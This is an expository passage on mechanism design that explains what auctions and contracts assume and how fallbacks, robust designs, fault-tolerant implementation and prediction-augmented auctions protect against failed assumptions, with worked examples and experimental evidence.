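# Fallbacks and safety valves for mechanisms whose assumptions fail

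## What a mechanism assumes and what a fallback has to specify

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for people who follow their own interests and know things the rule-maker does not. A set of such rules is called a mechanism, and examples include auctions, voting procedures, markets in pollution permits and treaties with penalties. Leonid Hurwicz began the field in 1960 and shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for it with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. Every mechanism rests on assumptions about the people who will use it and the conditions they will face. If an assumption is false, the normal rules can produce a bad result or no result at all. A fallback is the rule that then takes over. Designers disagree about whether to write one in advance, whom to trust with it, and whether its mere existence does harm.

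The designer chooses the rules, and each participant holds private information, typically about how much they value the possible outcomes. As the Nobel committee recounts in *Popular information* (2007), Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. To predict what participants will do, the designer looks for an equilibrium, a set of messages, one from each participant, where nobody could do better by changing only their own message.

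A mechanism is incentive compatible if each participant does best by acting as the designer intends, which usually means reporting truthfully. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, gives a demanding version of this condition, which in simpler notation reads

$$U(t, s \mid t) \ge U(r, s \mid t)$$

Here $t$ is a participant's true private information, $r$ is any false report of hers, and $s$ stands for everyone else's reports. $U(r, s \mid t)$ measures how much she likes the outcome of reports $r$ and $s$ when her true information is $t$. The inequality has to hold for every participant, whatever the others report. A weaker version requires only that she do at least as well on average by reporting truthfully as by lying, given what she believes about the others.

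Participants can usually also stay away, so each must expect at least as much from joining as from staying out. This participation constraint can limit what a mechanism achieves. In the Nobel committee's example, Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Both name a price at the same moment, and if Peter's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. Erika gains by asking for more than her true value and Peter by offering less than his, so in the best equilibrium they trade only when his value exceeds hers by at least 1/4, and they miss some trades that would have benefited both. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no other mechanism produces larger gains from trade on average in this situation, as long as both sides are free to walk away.

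### What a design takes for granted

Much of what can go wrong concerns beliefs. If honesty is the best strategy only on average, it is best only for someone with the right estimate of the other participants, and the designer has to know those estimates. In the survey *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, Carroll (2018) thinks this is probably the worry that economists voice most often (many of them call it the Wilson critique). People deciding whether to join may also fail to imagine some of the things that can happen to them, as *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) points out, so a mechanism can satisfy the participation constraint when they join and violate it later.

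The designer also assumes that participants work out what is best for them and do it. This can be hard even when the best strategy is simple. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid, and bidding one's true value is always optimal. The same holds in an ascending auction, where the price climbs until one bidder is left, and traditional theory treats the two as equivalent. But Carroll notes that only the ascending auction lets a bidder see that honesty is best without reasoning about how the others' strategies affect her.

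Participants must also choose their strategies separately. Bidders who agree beforehand to hold their bids down, or who resell to each other afterwards, are playing a different game from the one the designer analysed.

Mechanisms also rely on numerical assumptions, and a small error in one can do a lot of damage. Carroll describes a seller facing a buyer whose value is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The best price is 2, which two of the three possible buyers will pay, for an expected profit of 4/3. If the middle value is really 1.99, that buyer won't pay 2, and expected profit falls by half, to 2/3. In other cases the danger is a large shock. A regulator who fixes the number of pollution permits, for example, assumes that cutting emissions will not cost many times the forecast.

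Whoever enforces a mechanism must also be able to check the facts it depends on. Suppose a buyer and a seller agree to trade a good not yet made, at a price of 20 if its quality turns out low and 30 if high. Both will recognise the quality when they see it, but a court lacks the expertise to judge it and therefore cannot enforce the price clause.

The last issue is enforcement. Outside courts can enforce a private contract, but a constitution has no comparable outside enforcer. Brooks (2026), in the summer-school lecture *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, argues that theorists have neglected this problem and recalls that Hurwicz titled his Nobel lecture "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?"

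### A failure worked through: the side-bet auction

The field's best-known example of a mechanism that relies too heavily on its assumptions is an auction with a bet attached. Myerson noticed the possibility in 1981, but the credit usually goes to Cremer and McLean's *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988), which shows when a seller who does not know the bidders' values can earn as much, on average, as one who does. Carroll gives a version small enough to check by hand.

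Two bidders want one object. With probability 1/2, their values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1; otherwise, a single such draw gives both bidders the same value. Each bidder knows her own value but not which case has arisen. The seller asks both to report their values, sells to the higher bidder at the value she reported, and breaks ties with a coin toss. To take part, each bidder must also accept a side bet with the seller, who pays her 1 if the two reports are identical and collects 1 from her if they differ.

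A bidder who reports honestly and expects the other to do the same has an expected payoff of zero. If she wins the object, she pays what it is worth to her, so she gains nothing from it. The reports match half the time, so the bet is also worth nothing on average. She would also get zero by not taking part, so she is just willing to join.

Suppose she reports some $r$ below her true value $v$. She can win only in the independent case, and then only if the other value is below $r$, so her expected gain on the object is $\tfrac{1}{2}r(v-r)$, which is never more than 1/8. But the chance that the other report exactly equals her false one is zero, so she loses the bet for certain and pays 1. She therefore does much better by reporting honestly. The seller collects the full value of the object to whoever values it more, which averages 7/12, or about 0.58. An ordinary second-price auction with a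 minimum price of 1/2 would bring him about 0.40.

But suppose the values are always independent and the bidders know it. Two independent draws from a continuous range practically never coincide. An honest bidder makes nothing on the object and loses the bet every time. Shading her bid no longer helps enough, since she could gain at most 1/4 on the object against an honest rival and would still lose at least 3/4 overall. Both bidders therefore stay away, and the seller, who expected 0.58, sells nothing.

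A smaller error is enough. If the values coincide with probability $p$, the bet is worth $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ to an honest bidder. At $p=0.45$ she expects to lose 0.1 and stays out. At $p=0.55$ the seller unnecessarily pays each bidder 0.1 on average. Participation depends on what the bidders believe $p$ is, so they may stay out even when the seller has estimated it correctly. Collusion is worse for the seller. If two bidders agree always to report zero, their reports always match, so each collects 1 and one of them gets the object for free. Neither has any reason to break the agreement.

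Carroll says that nobody proposed this auction for actual use and that it has served mainly as a warning to people who build models. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) lists the assumptions usually blamed for the result, which are that bidders do not mind risk, that the seller knows the exact probabilities, and that the bidders know them equally well. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, trace the result to the modelling choice of using a set of possible beliefs that leaves out mixtures of its own members. However, *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) shows that suitably altered side bets can still extract everything when the seller is a little unsure of the bidders' beliefs, provided the uncertainty is small enough. A careful seller could therefore build in some tolerance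 for error, but not for independent values, because then there is no correlation to bet on. Brooks points out that values are normally correlated, so the theory predicts full extraction everywhere, but economists do not observe it.

### The parts of a fallback

The seller's rules had nothing to say about an empty room. Rules that do provide for failure have to settle four things:

- the trigger, meaning the condition or decision that moves the mechanism off its normal rule;
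- the fallback rule, which governs from then on;
- who decides that the moment has come;
- the reopening rule, which says when and how normal operation resumes.

Lightning plans for outdoor sport have all four. The National Weather Service, the US forecasting agency, recommends that organisers write one and follow it without exception. Thunder can serve as the trigger, since anyone who hears it is probably within ten miles of the storm. Everyone then goes to a substantial building or, if there is none, a hard-topped car. A designated monitor makes the decision, and this should not be the coach, umpire or referee, who will be too busy to watch the sky. Play resumes no sooner than 30 minutes after the last thunder. The agency recommends deciding all this beforehand because officials without a plan may go by personal experience or by their wish to finish the game.

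A lightning plan is a suspension, which stops the mechanism for a fixed time or until someone restarts it. A safety valve relieves pressure while the mechanism keeps running. The National Board, the American boiler inspectors' organisation, describes a steam boiler's valve as opening automatically and closing again once the pressure has dropped far enough. The valve's design sets both when it opens and when it closes. An escape clause lets one party depart from an obligation for a time, on stated conditions and often at a cost. For example, a gym contract might let an injured member freeze her payments for three months if she provides a doctor's note and pays a small fee.

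An override gives someone the power to set the normal rule aside at their discretion, with no conditions fixed in advance. A police officer uses an override when waving traffic through a red light. Under the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), an international treaty, the instructions of officials directing traffic take precedence over signs, signals, road markings and traffic regulations. The treaty specifies who can override the rules and requires that drivers be able to recognise these officials from a distance, by day and by night, but it does not list the circumstances in which they may or may not step in.

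Who decides when a fallback takes effect can matter more than the wording of its trigger. A nineteenth-century steamboat captain could gain speed by weighting down the safety valve, at some risk to his passengers. In 1852 the U.S. Congress forbade anyone to load a valve beyond the permitted pressure. It also let inspectors take one valve "wholly from the control of all persons engaged in navigating such vessel", and required their certificate to record how they had secured it against interference. Traffic engineers similarly separate running the signals from deciding when to fall back. *Flashing Operation*, guidance from the Texas Department of Transportation, describes a device called a conflict monitor that watches the signals. When it senses a malfunction, the lights switch to flashing red in every direction.

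### Why an unused fallback still matters

Participants anticipate a fallback, so it can affect their behaviour even when nobody uses it. In the earlier example of a buyer and seller whose court cannot judge quality, the good might be worth 40 to the buyer if quality is low and 60 if it is high. John Moore and Rafael Repullo proposed a general solution in 1988, which Carroll applies to this case. The buyer reports the quality. The seller can accept the report and trade, at 20 for low quality or 30 for high, or she can challenge a report of low quality. After a challenge, the buyer pays a large fine and may then buy at 55. The fine goes to a third party, because a seller who kept it would always challenge. If quality is high, the buyer accepts because 60 is more than 55, and the seller earns 55 instead of 20. If quality is low, he refuses and she loses the sale. She therefore challenges only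 false reports. The buyer expects this and tells the truth, so nobody pays the fine.

The arrangement depends on the buyer and seller both being certain of the quality they saw. Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2012 that a very small chance of misperceiving it can make the arrangement fail. A seller who sees high quality and hears "low" must conclude that one of them has made a mistake, and she cannot tell which. If the mistake is hers, a challenge loses the sale. She becomes reluctant to challenge, and a buyer who expects this can lie without fear of the fine.

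A fallback also affects what a mechanism must offer people to get them to join. In *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment*, Balzer and Schneider (2022) study mechanisms that compete with a status quo. If one party vetoes the mechanism, everyone plays the game they would have played without it. The designer has to account for what each party could get by vetoing, even if no one ever does.

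The side-bet auction shows that this can ruin a mechanism even when all its assumptions are true. Suppose the seller has the correct odds this time, but adds a fallback of holding an ordinary second-price auction with a minimum price of 1/2 if either bidder declines the bet. A bidder whose value is 1 expects to gain nothing from the side-bet auction and 3/16 from the ordinary one, so she declines, as does every other bidder with a value above 1/2.

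Tilman Börgers and Doug Smith, whose work Carroll also surveys, consider a vote in which people may look for a compromise, but any one of them can force a return to random dictatorship, where a voter drawn by lot picks the outcome. Because each voter can fall back on the lottery, nobody expects to do worse than under the lottery alone, and some expect to do better.

Whether parties can reach an agreement may depend on how attractive the fallback is. In an example from Brooks, two parties divide a surplus worth 1. If they fail to agree, the surplus shrinks to $\delta$, and they may be unsure how it would be split. When $\delta$ is below 1/2, a designer can make agreement almost certain whatever the parties know. When $\delta$ is above 2/3, they may have information under which no mechanism gives any chance of agreement. Brooks calls participation constraints "a reduced form for whatever happens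 if someone challenges the mechanism", and he wants theorists to model what happens then, including the mechanism's replacement.

People who design institutions have taken four positions on fallbacks. Some would build the mechanism to work in every circumstance they cannot rule out, so that it needs no fallback. Others would write the fallback in advance, including its trigger and reopening rule, before anyone knows whom it will favour. A third group doubts that anyone can write rules for a crisis nobody has seen, and would leave the decision to a person or body with the power to act when it comes. A fourth would bind everyone to the normal rule without exception, because it thinks people who know about a fallback will plan around it.

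## The case for mechanisms that need no fallback

The most direct way to deal with a fragile assumption is to design a mechanism that doesn't need it. If a mechanism works whatever its participants believe, nobody has to write a trigger for mistaken beliefs, decide whether it applies, or worry that someone will set it off on purpose. But this requirement is demanding, and economists have spent some forty years working out what a designer can still achieve under it.

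### Rules that do not depend on beliefs

The economist Robert Wilson made the case in 1987. He expected progress in game theory to depend on "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge required" for useful work on practical problems. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Wilson thought game theorists were justified in analysing the printed rules of an auction, which come close to this standard. He thought they were much less justified in treating one bidder's estimate of another's preferences as common knowledge too.

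*An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) starts from the observation that theorists kept finding optimal mechanisms that were too complicated to use, while practitioners argued for simpler ones that looked inferior on paper. Some researchers restricted themselves to simple rules because these seemed safer. Bergemann and Morris wanted to derive the simple rules instead of imposing them. They argue that if the optimal solution is too sensitive to use, the original description of the problem was presumably flawed. They propose spelling out what the model treats as common knowledge and then assuming less of it.

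Their best-known result concerns ex post incentive compatibility. A mechanism has this property if each participant, on learning everyone else's private information afterwards, would still be content to have reported her own truthfully, provided the others did so too. For the sale of a single object, Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2021), in *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design*, give a condition that in slightly different letters reads

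$$v\,q(v,s) - p(v,s) \;\ge\; v\,q(r,s) - p(r,s) \qquad \text{for all } v,\ r \text{ and } s$$

Here $v$ is what the object is worth to a bidder, $r$ is any other value she might report, and $s$ is whatever she does not know when she bids, such as her rivals' values. Her chance of getting the object is $q$ and her payment is $p$. No probability of $s$ appears, so her beliefs about $s$ do not affect what she should do.

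A second-price auction satisfies the condition. Suppose a bidder values the item at 70 and bids 70. If her strongest rival bids 50, she wins and pays 50, as she would with any other winning bid. If the rival bids 90, she loses, and she could have won only by paying more than the item is worth to her. Either way, she doesn't regret her bid. In an auction where the winner pays her own bid, she would want to bid 51 against a rival who bids 50, but 66 against one who bids 65. She therefore has to guess the rival's bid, and the designer has to predict her guess.

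The condition is weaker than the inequality in the previous section, which required honesty to be best even against rivals who lie. The two are equivalent when each bidder's value depends only on her own information. But suppose two companies bid for an oil field, and the field is worth a company's own estimate plus half its rival's. The auctioneer sells to the company with the higher estimate and charges what the field would be worth to that company if its estimate equaled its rival's. With honest estimates of 60 and 40, the winner pays 60 for a field worth 80 to it and could not have done better by lying. If the rival falsely reports 58, however, the honest winner pays 87 for a field still worth 80 to it, and would have done better to report a low estimate and lose.

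Bergemann and Morris proved in 2005 that in separable environments, a designer can obtain the outcomes she wants under every possible set of beliefs if and only if those outcomes are ex post incentive compatible. Separable environments include any problem with a single acceptable outcome for each combination of private information, and auctions in which the designer cares who gets the object but doesn't restrict payments.

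If honesty is best whatever the others' information turns out to be, it is also best on average under any beliefs about that information. Conversely, if honesty is best under every possible set of beliefs, it must be best for a bidder who is certain that her rival's value is 50, for one who is certain that it is 51, and so on, which is the ex post condition. (The side-bet auction fails here, since a bidder who is certain that her rival's value differs from hers would refuse the bet.) The hard part is showing that the designer gains nothing by asking people about their beliefs as well as their values, and this is where separability matters.

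In many standard settings, a designer who wants slight protection against wrong assumptions about bidders' beliefs has to give up as much as one who wants complete protection. Lopomo and colleagues let each bidder's beliefs be any mixture that puts weight $1-\varepsilon$ on the expected beliefs and weight $\varepsilon$ on arbitrary ones. They show that, under some regularity conditions, only ex post incentive compatible auctions are robust to these deviations, however small $\varepsilon$ is. This strengthens the case for second-price auctions.

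A designer who wants a mechanism that needs no fallback sometimes has to ignore what participants report. Philippe Jehiel and colleagues showed in 2006 that when each participant's information has several dimensions and affects what the outcomes are worth to the others, the only rules that generally qualify (leaving lotteries aside) choose the same outcome whatever anyone reports.

### Participants who make mistakes

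Ex post incentive compatibility protects a designer against wrong assumptions about what people believe, but not against people who fail to act in their own interest. In a second-price auction, for example, one confused bidder who bids above everyone's true value wins the object instead of the person who values it most, even if all the others bid honestly.

Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, addresses this with an idea from computer science, where engineers design networks that compute correctly even when some processors fail. He supposes that up to $k$ of the $n$ participants may be faulty, whether because they are confused, malicious or want something the mechanism does not offer. Nobody knows who the faulty participants are, exactly how many there are or what they will do.

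Eliaz defines an equilibrium as a list of recommended actions, one for each participant. Each sound participant's recommended action must be best for her whichever group of up to $k$ others is faulty and whatever that group does, as long as the remaining sound participants follow their recommendations. With $k=0$ this is an ordinary equilibrium, and with $k=n-1$ each recommended action must be best whatever anyone else does. Eliaz also requires the outcome to still be right after any $k$ people depart from their recommended actions, and the second-price auction fails this requirement.

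He then shows which goals a designer can reach. She starts with a choice rule, which lists the acceptable outcomes for each set of preferences. With at least three participants, two conditions on this rule are sufficient, provided that

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}n - 1$$

The first condition, $k$-monotonicity, applies when the rule accepts an outcome under one set of preferences but drops it under another. There must then be an alternative that at least $k+1$ participants originally liked no better than the outcome, and that at least one of them now strictly prefers to it. The second condition, no veto power, requires the rule to accept any outcome that all participants but one rank at the top, whatever the last one thinks. The bound on $k$ ensures that one sound participant and all the faulty ones together fall short of a majority. With nine participants, $\tfrac{1}{2}n-1$ is 3.5, so the designer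 can tolerate up to three faulty ones.

One of Eliaz's own mechanisms, for example, allocates an apartment among nine people. Each would most like to get it, would otherwise want it to go to whoever values it most, and would rather nobody got it than see it go to anyone else. They all know who values it most, but the organiser does not, so he asks each of them to name a recipient. If at least six name the same person, that person gets the apartment. If exactly five do, that person still gets it unless the other four all agree on someone outside their group, who then gets it instead. If fewer than five agree, the organiser keeps the apartment, unless exactly one group of four agrees on a recipient and that recipient is one of the four.

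Suppose every sound member names the right person, Anna. Three faulty members cannot change the result, because Anna still has six votes. A sound member who joined them could help give the apartment to someone else, but not to himself, and he would rather Anna had it. The provision for four dissenters exists in case the majority settles on the wrong person. Any four members include at least one who is sound, so the faulty members cannot use this provision alone.

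Eliaz acknowledges that his mechanisms can also have bad equilibria, which persist if everyone is confident that nobody is faulty. He considers them unlikely, because people would have to predict one another's guesses about the faulty participants very precisely. He also notes that a mechanism built for three faulty participants may fail when the true maximum is two. More patterns of behaviour count as equilibria when there are fewer faults to guard against, and some of them may lead to the wrong outcome. The participants must also all know one another's preferences and the value of $k$, so the design removes one common-knowledge assumption but still relies on others.

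### The buyer and the seller, with a small chance of error

Some reasonable goals fail $k$-monotonicity even when nobody is faulty. When $k=0$, it becomes Eric Maskin's condition that an acceptable outcome must remain acceptable if it has not fallen in anyone's ranking. The buyer and seller of the previous section want to trade at 20 if quality is low and at 30 if it is high, which violates this condition. When quality goes from low to high, trading at 20 does not fall in either party's ranking, but it is no longer acceptable under their goal. Carroll points out that any mechanism in which both parties move at the same time will therefore have bad equilibria, such as one where both always report low quality.

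John Moore and Rafael Repullo got around this by having the parties move in turn. If the seller challenges a report of "low", the buyer pays a fine and may then buy at 55. Suppose quality is high, so the good is worth 60 to the buyer rather than 40. An honest buyer gains 60 − 30 = 30. A buyer who reports "low" gains 40 if the seller doesn't challenge, but only 5 minus the fine if she does, so the mechanism works only if she is willing to challenge.

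Suppose the buyer and seller each independently misread the quality with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and the buyer truthfully reports what he sees. Suppose also that high and low quality are equally likely beforehand. If the seller sees high quality but the buyer reports low, either the quality is low and the seller misread it, or it is high and the buyer misread it. Both cases have probability $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, so they are equally likely however small $\varepsilon$ is.

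If she challenges, the buyer can tell that she saw high quality, and he too now thinks the odds are even. The good is worth 50 to him on average, so he turns down the offer at 55. He has already paid the fine, so it doesn't affect this choice. The seller would end up with nothing instead of 20, so she does not challenge. A buyer who sees high quality can then say "low" and save 10, so honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium.

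This can happen even when the odds are uneven. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which the buyer is much less likely to err than the seller, so a seller who hears a report that contradicts what she saw concludes that she herself was almost certainly wrong.

They also prove, more generally, that if a mechanism unfolds in stages, has finitely many possible actions, and achieves a goal that violates Maskin's condition, then some arbitrarily small error in what people know will create an equilibrium with the wrong outcome. A designer can use stages to reach goals that a simultaneous mechanism cannot, but she has to rely on people being certain of what they saw.

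*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, objects that this allows too many kinds of error, since people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else. That seems true of most trades, but it does not solve the problem for the buyer and seller here, because the buyer's better information is what makes the seller doubt herself.

### What happened in the laboratory

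Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018) tested the mechanism on paid volunteers in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*. The good was worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer, who announced a value and paid half of it. If the seller challenged the announcement, the buyer instead paid a fine of 25 and received a second offer, at a price of 25 if he had announced 20 and 75 if he had announced 70. If he accepted, the seller received both the price and the fine. If he refused, the seller also paid 25 and nobody got the good.

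With perfect information, the later stages went almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged more than 90% of lies and fewer than 5% of honest announcements. Buyers accepted the second offer more than 90% of the time after lying and never after telling the truth. Yet buyers with a high-value good lied more than 30% of the time.

At these rates, buyers earned less on average by lying than by telling the truth. An honest buyer with a good worth 70 keeps 35 if the seller doesn't challenge him and loses 25 if she does, for an average of at least 32. A liar keeps 60 if he isn't challenged and 20 if he is challenged and accepts the second offer, for an average of at most 24. But a buyer who expects sellers to challenge one honest announcement in five would do better to lie, and many buyers feared challenges of this kind. When the experimenters asked buyers directly, most of the liars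 expected lying to pay more than honesty. So did most of the buyers who told the truth, which suggests that much of the honesty in the experiment came from people who preferred to be honest.

The experimenters then changed the rules so that sellers could not challenge an announcement of "high". With perfect information, lying fell sharply. This fix works only where a single party has to be kept honest, and it did not solve misperception. When buyers and sellers received information that was right 95% or 90% of the time, the share of buyers who saw a high value and announced a low one rose by 15 to 25 percentage points and did not fall with experience. Lying was as common with 99% accurate information as with 95%. It also stayed common under the simpler rules.

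These experimenters had deliberately made revenge expensive, since a buyer who refused a good worth 70 at a price of 25 gave up 45. *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014) studied a version in which revenge was cheap. Sellers could make a costly effort to raise the good's value, and buyers could announce values that were only slightly too low. The second offer was priced just above the announced value, so a buyer who had slightly understated the value had little to gain by accepting it. He had already paid a large fine by then, and refusing cost the seller both the sale and a fine of her own.

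Buyers refused about 80% of second offers. Sellers expected this and seldom challenged small lies, which made such lies safe to tell. Fehr and colleagues considered whether the refusals might be random errors, but random errors would also have led buyers to accept offers they should have refused. Participants had answered a questionnaire about retaliation two weeks before the experiment, and buyers who reported a strong tendency to retaliate told significantly more small lies. When pairs could choose whether to use the mechanism, most opted out.

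Two redesigns did not help much. A stronger incentive for buyers to be honest reduced small lies, but buyers still refused many second offers, and only 35% of pairs chose to keep the mechanism. With a smaller fine, buyers told the truth 34.5% of the time, refused 65% of second offers after small lies, and kept the mechanism in 36% of cases.

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) later had more success. *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* adds the desire to retaliate to the theory and uses it to develop a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. They conclude that designers should tailor mechanisms to how people behave. This is sensible advice, but it departs from Wilson's programme, because the new mechanism works by assuming more about the participants and could fail among people who retaliate differently.

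### Guarantees and where they end

A designer can also list the circumstances she can't rule out and choose the mechanism with the best worst-case result across them. For example, an owner hiring a manager might know that he can produce 100 at a personal cost of 20, but not what else he could do. If she pays him 40% of output, he can be sure of 40 − 20 = 20. He will do something else only if it leaves him at least as well off, so his pay will be at least 20, output at least 50, and her own share at least 30. Carroll proved in 2015 that paying a fixed share is optimal in this worst-case sense. If the owner were certain that the manager had no other options, she could pay him barely 20 and keep 80, whereas the 40% contract leaves her with 60.

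Similar reasoning can justify ignoring some information altogether. Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, consider a firm that has good data on what its divisions need but no idea how the manager who allocates resources weighs one division against another. The firm could try to exploit his priorities, perhaps by giving him a common budget for all the divisions. They find conditions under which it does better, in the worst case, to set each division's budget separately and never ask about his priorities. Roughly, the conditions require that managers who face the same needs but have different priorities all be tempted by the same misreport. If their temptations differ, the firm can sometimes gain by treating them differently.

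But the list of circumstances is itself an assumption. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, describe a seller who knows only that the median buyer values her good at, say, 100. Charging 100 gives her the best guarantee, an average of 50 per buyer, because at least half of all buyers will pay it. In the worst case, half of them value the good at 0 and the other half at exactly 100. If that second half would pay only 99.99, she sells nothing. A price of 95 would have guaranteed her an average of 47.50 per buyer as long as the median was at least 95.

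Ball and Kattwinkel find the same weakness in several published solutions, including rules for delegating the choice of a project and for pricing when the seller wants to minimise regret. It tends to arise when the worst case is concentrated on a few exact values and the designer has tuned the mechanism to them. Carroll's fixed-share contract doesn't have this weakness, and neither does drawing a price at random from a range when the seller knows the average value and a limit on how spread out the values are. For designs that fail, the paper proposes adding every distribution within a chosen distance of the original list and solving the problem again. The new guarantee no longer collapses at the edge of the list, but the designer still has to choose the distance.

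Feng and Liu (2026), in *Stable Mechanisms*, observe that a mechanism produces data as people use it, and that the data may rule out the worst case that justified the mechanism. The guarantee would then still hold, but it would no longer serve its purpose. For example, after enough sales, the seller who draws her price at random knows what share of customers buys at each price in her range. Unless all those prices earn the same, she can see which earns the most, and she has little reason to keep randomising.

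Feng and Liu call a mechanism stable if it is optimal under at least one belief that fits the data it generates, and robustly stable if this still holds after a little more of the truth is revealed. A seller who posts a single price learns only what share of buyers will pay it, so many prices can be stable. The robustly stable prices are those where a small change in either direction would not raise revenue. If revenue has a single peak, the only such price is the one she would choose if she knew the buyers' values. If it has several peaks, she may stay at a lower one indefinitely.

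The argument assumes that the population of buyers stays the same. A seller who worries that next year's customers will be different has a reason to keep her guarantee even if this year's data make it look too cautious. But she will have to defend it to people who can see what it costs, which gets harder with each year that the guarantee isn't needed.

A designer who takes this position can promise safety only within a class of failures that she has stated beforehand, and she accepts a worse result when nothing goes wrong. In the two-bidder example of the previous section, a seller who uses a second-price auction with a minimum price earns about 0.40 on average, whereas the side-bet auction would have earned him 0.58 if its assumptions held. The apartment example shows what can happen outside the stated class. If a fourth candidate is faulty, and the four agree on an undeserving recipient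 outside their group while the other five all name Anna, as the organiser recommends, the apartment goes to that recipient instead of Anna.

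## The case for a fallback written in advance

Designers who write a fallback in advance hope to give up less in normal times than they would with a mechanism built for every circumstance. They run a better but more fragile mechanism and switch to a safer rule only if a specified event occurs.

In principle, a mechanism's designers could write a rule for every event. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), describes this ideal as a schedule of instructions that depend on how things turn out, and explains why no regulator could issue one. It would be expensive to draw up and hard to understand, and parts of it would depend on facts that only the regulated firm knows. By the time the regulator finished it, conditions would have changed and she would need another. A fallback is a schedule with only two or three entries. The case for it rests on how much even one extra entry can achieve,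 which economists have worked out for auctions, pollution permits and trade agreements.

### An auction with a forecast that may be wrong

Suppose a company sells an e-book that costs nothing to copy, and each customer wants one copy. A forecaster uses past sales to predict which single price would bring in the most revenue. *Auctions with Price Predictions* (Prasad, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the seller can gain from the forecast while protecting against a bad one.

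With probability $\alpha$, the seller posts the predicted price to everyone. Otherwise, she ignores the prediction and runs an auction that doesn't need one. With two bidders, she can use cross-pricing, which offers each bidder a copy at the price the other bid. Neither bidder can influence their own price, so both do best by bidding their true values.

Two numbers describe the result. Consistency, $c$, is the share of the best single-price revenue that the seller can count on if the prediction is right. Robustness, $r$, is the share she can count on whatever the prediction, measured against a lower benchmark that considers only prices at which at least two people buy. The lower benchmark is necessary because, if one bidder's value may be arbitrarily far above the others', no truthful auction can promise a fixed share of it. For this seller,

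$$c = \alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad r = \frac{1-\alpha}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ measures how far the best prediction-free auction can fall short of the lower benchmark. With two bidders, that benchmark is twice the lower value, because both would buy at that price. Cross-pricing always earns at least the lower value, so $\lambda$ is 2. It rises to about 2.42 as the number of bidders grows.

A seller who sets $\alpha=0.8$ is therefore guaranteed 80% of the full benchmark if the prediction is right and 10% of the lower benchmark if it is wrong. Suppose the bidders value the book at 100 and 30. The best single price is 100, which one of them will pay. If the forecaster says 100, the seller earns 100 with probability 0.8 and 30 otherwise, for an average of 86. If the forecaster says 101, nobody buys at the posted price, and the seller earns only from cross-pricing. That averages 0.2 × 30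 = 6, which is exactly 10% of the lower benchmark of 60.

No truthful auction can improve one of these guarantees without weakening the other. Prasad and colleagues prove that

$$c + \lambda r \le 1$$

for every auction in which honesty is best for each bidder however the coin lands and whatever the others do. In such an auction, a bidder's own bid cannot affect the price she faces, only whether she accepts it. To see what this costs the seller when there are two bidders, let the prediction be some very large number $H$. Draw each bidder's value independently, so that the chance of its being at least $x$ is $1/x$ for every $x$ from 1 to $H$. An offer at price $x$ then succeeds with probability $1/x$ and brings in $x$, so it earns 1 on average, whatever $x$ is. However cleverly the seller sets her prices, she cannot average more than 1 per bidder, or 2 in total.

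The revenue for both guarantees must come from this total. Usually both values are below $H/2$ and the prediction is wrong. The seller must then earn $r$ times twice the lower value, which averages about 4, so robustness requires $4r$ of the total. Occasionally one bidder has the value $H$ and the other is below $H/2$. The prediction is then right, and the seller must earn at least $cH$. This happens with probability about $2/H$, so consistency requires $2c$. Their sum cannot exceed 2, so $4r+2c\le 2$, which is the frontier for two bidders.

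The seller triggers the fallback by a coin toss that ignores the evidence. With $\alpha=0.8$, the toss triggers it in 20% of the cases where the prediction is right and fails to trigger it in 80% of the cases where the prediction is wrong. The proof also covers auctions that check one bidder's bid for signs of a bad forecast before setting the other's price, and they cannot beat the coin toss on both guarantees. Some randomness is essential. If one bid is low, a seller who never randomises must still offer the other bidder a high price, in case that bidder's value makes the prediction right. When both values are low, both bidders therefore face high prices, and she sells nothing.

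The frontier concerns guarantees against the worst case, so a seller who knew how her forecasts tend to fail might earn more on average with another rule. It also treats a near miss as harshly as a wild error. If everyone values the book at 100, a forecast of 99 is nearly perfect and a forecast of 101 sells nothing. To guard against this, the seller can sometimes post a price below the forecast, but this protection comes out of the same total:

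$$c + \lambda r + \int_0^\infty \rho(s)\,ds \le 1$$

Here $\rho(s)$ is the share of the full benchmark that she guarantees when the forecast is too high by a factor of $e^s$. For example, she could still use cross-pricing one time in five, but otherwise draw her price at random between zero and the forecast. She would then be guaranteed at least 20% of the benchmark if the forecast were half or double the right price, but her guarantee for an exactly right forecast would fall from 80% to 40%.

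Better information would ease the trade-off. Prasad and colleagues note that a seller with a forecast of every bidder's value can trust it completely and still keep a guarantee in case the forecast is wrong. If she has only a price forecast and trusts it completely, she has no guarantee.

### A ceiling on the price of pollution permits

The seller in the auction finds out whether her forecast was wrong only when it is too late to matter. A pollution regulator, however, can see from a market price that her cost estimate was too low while firms are still deciding how much to pollute.

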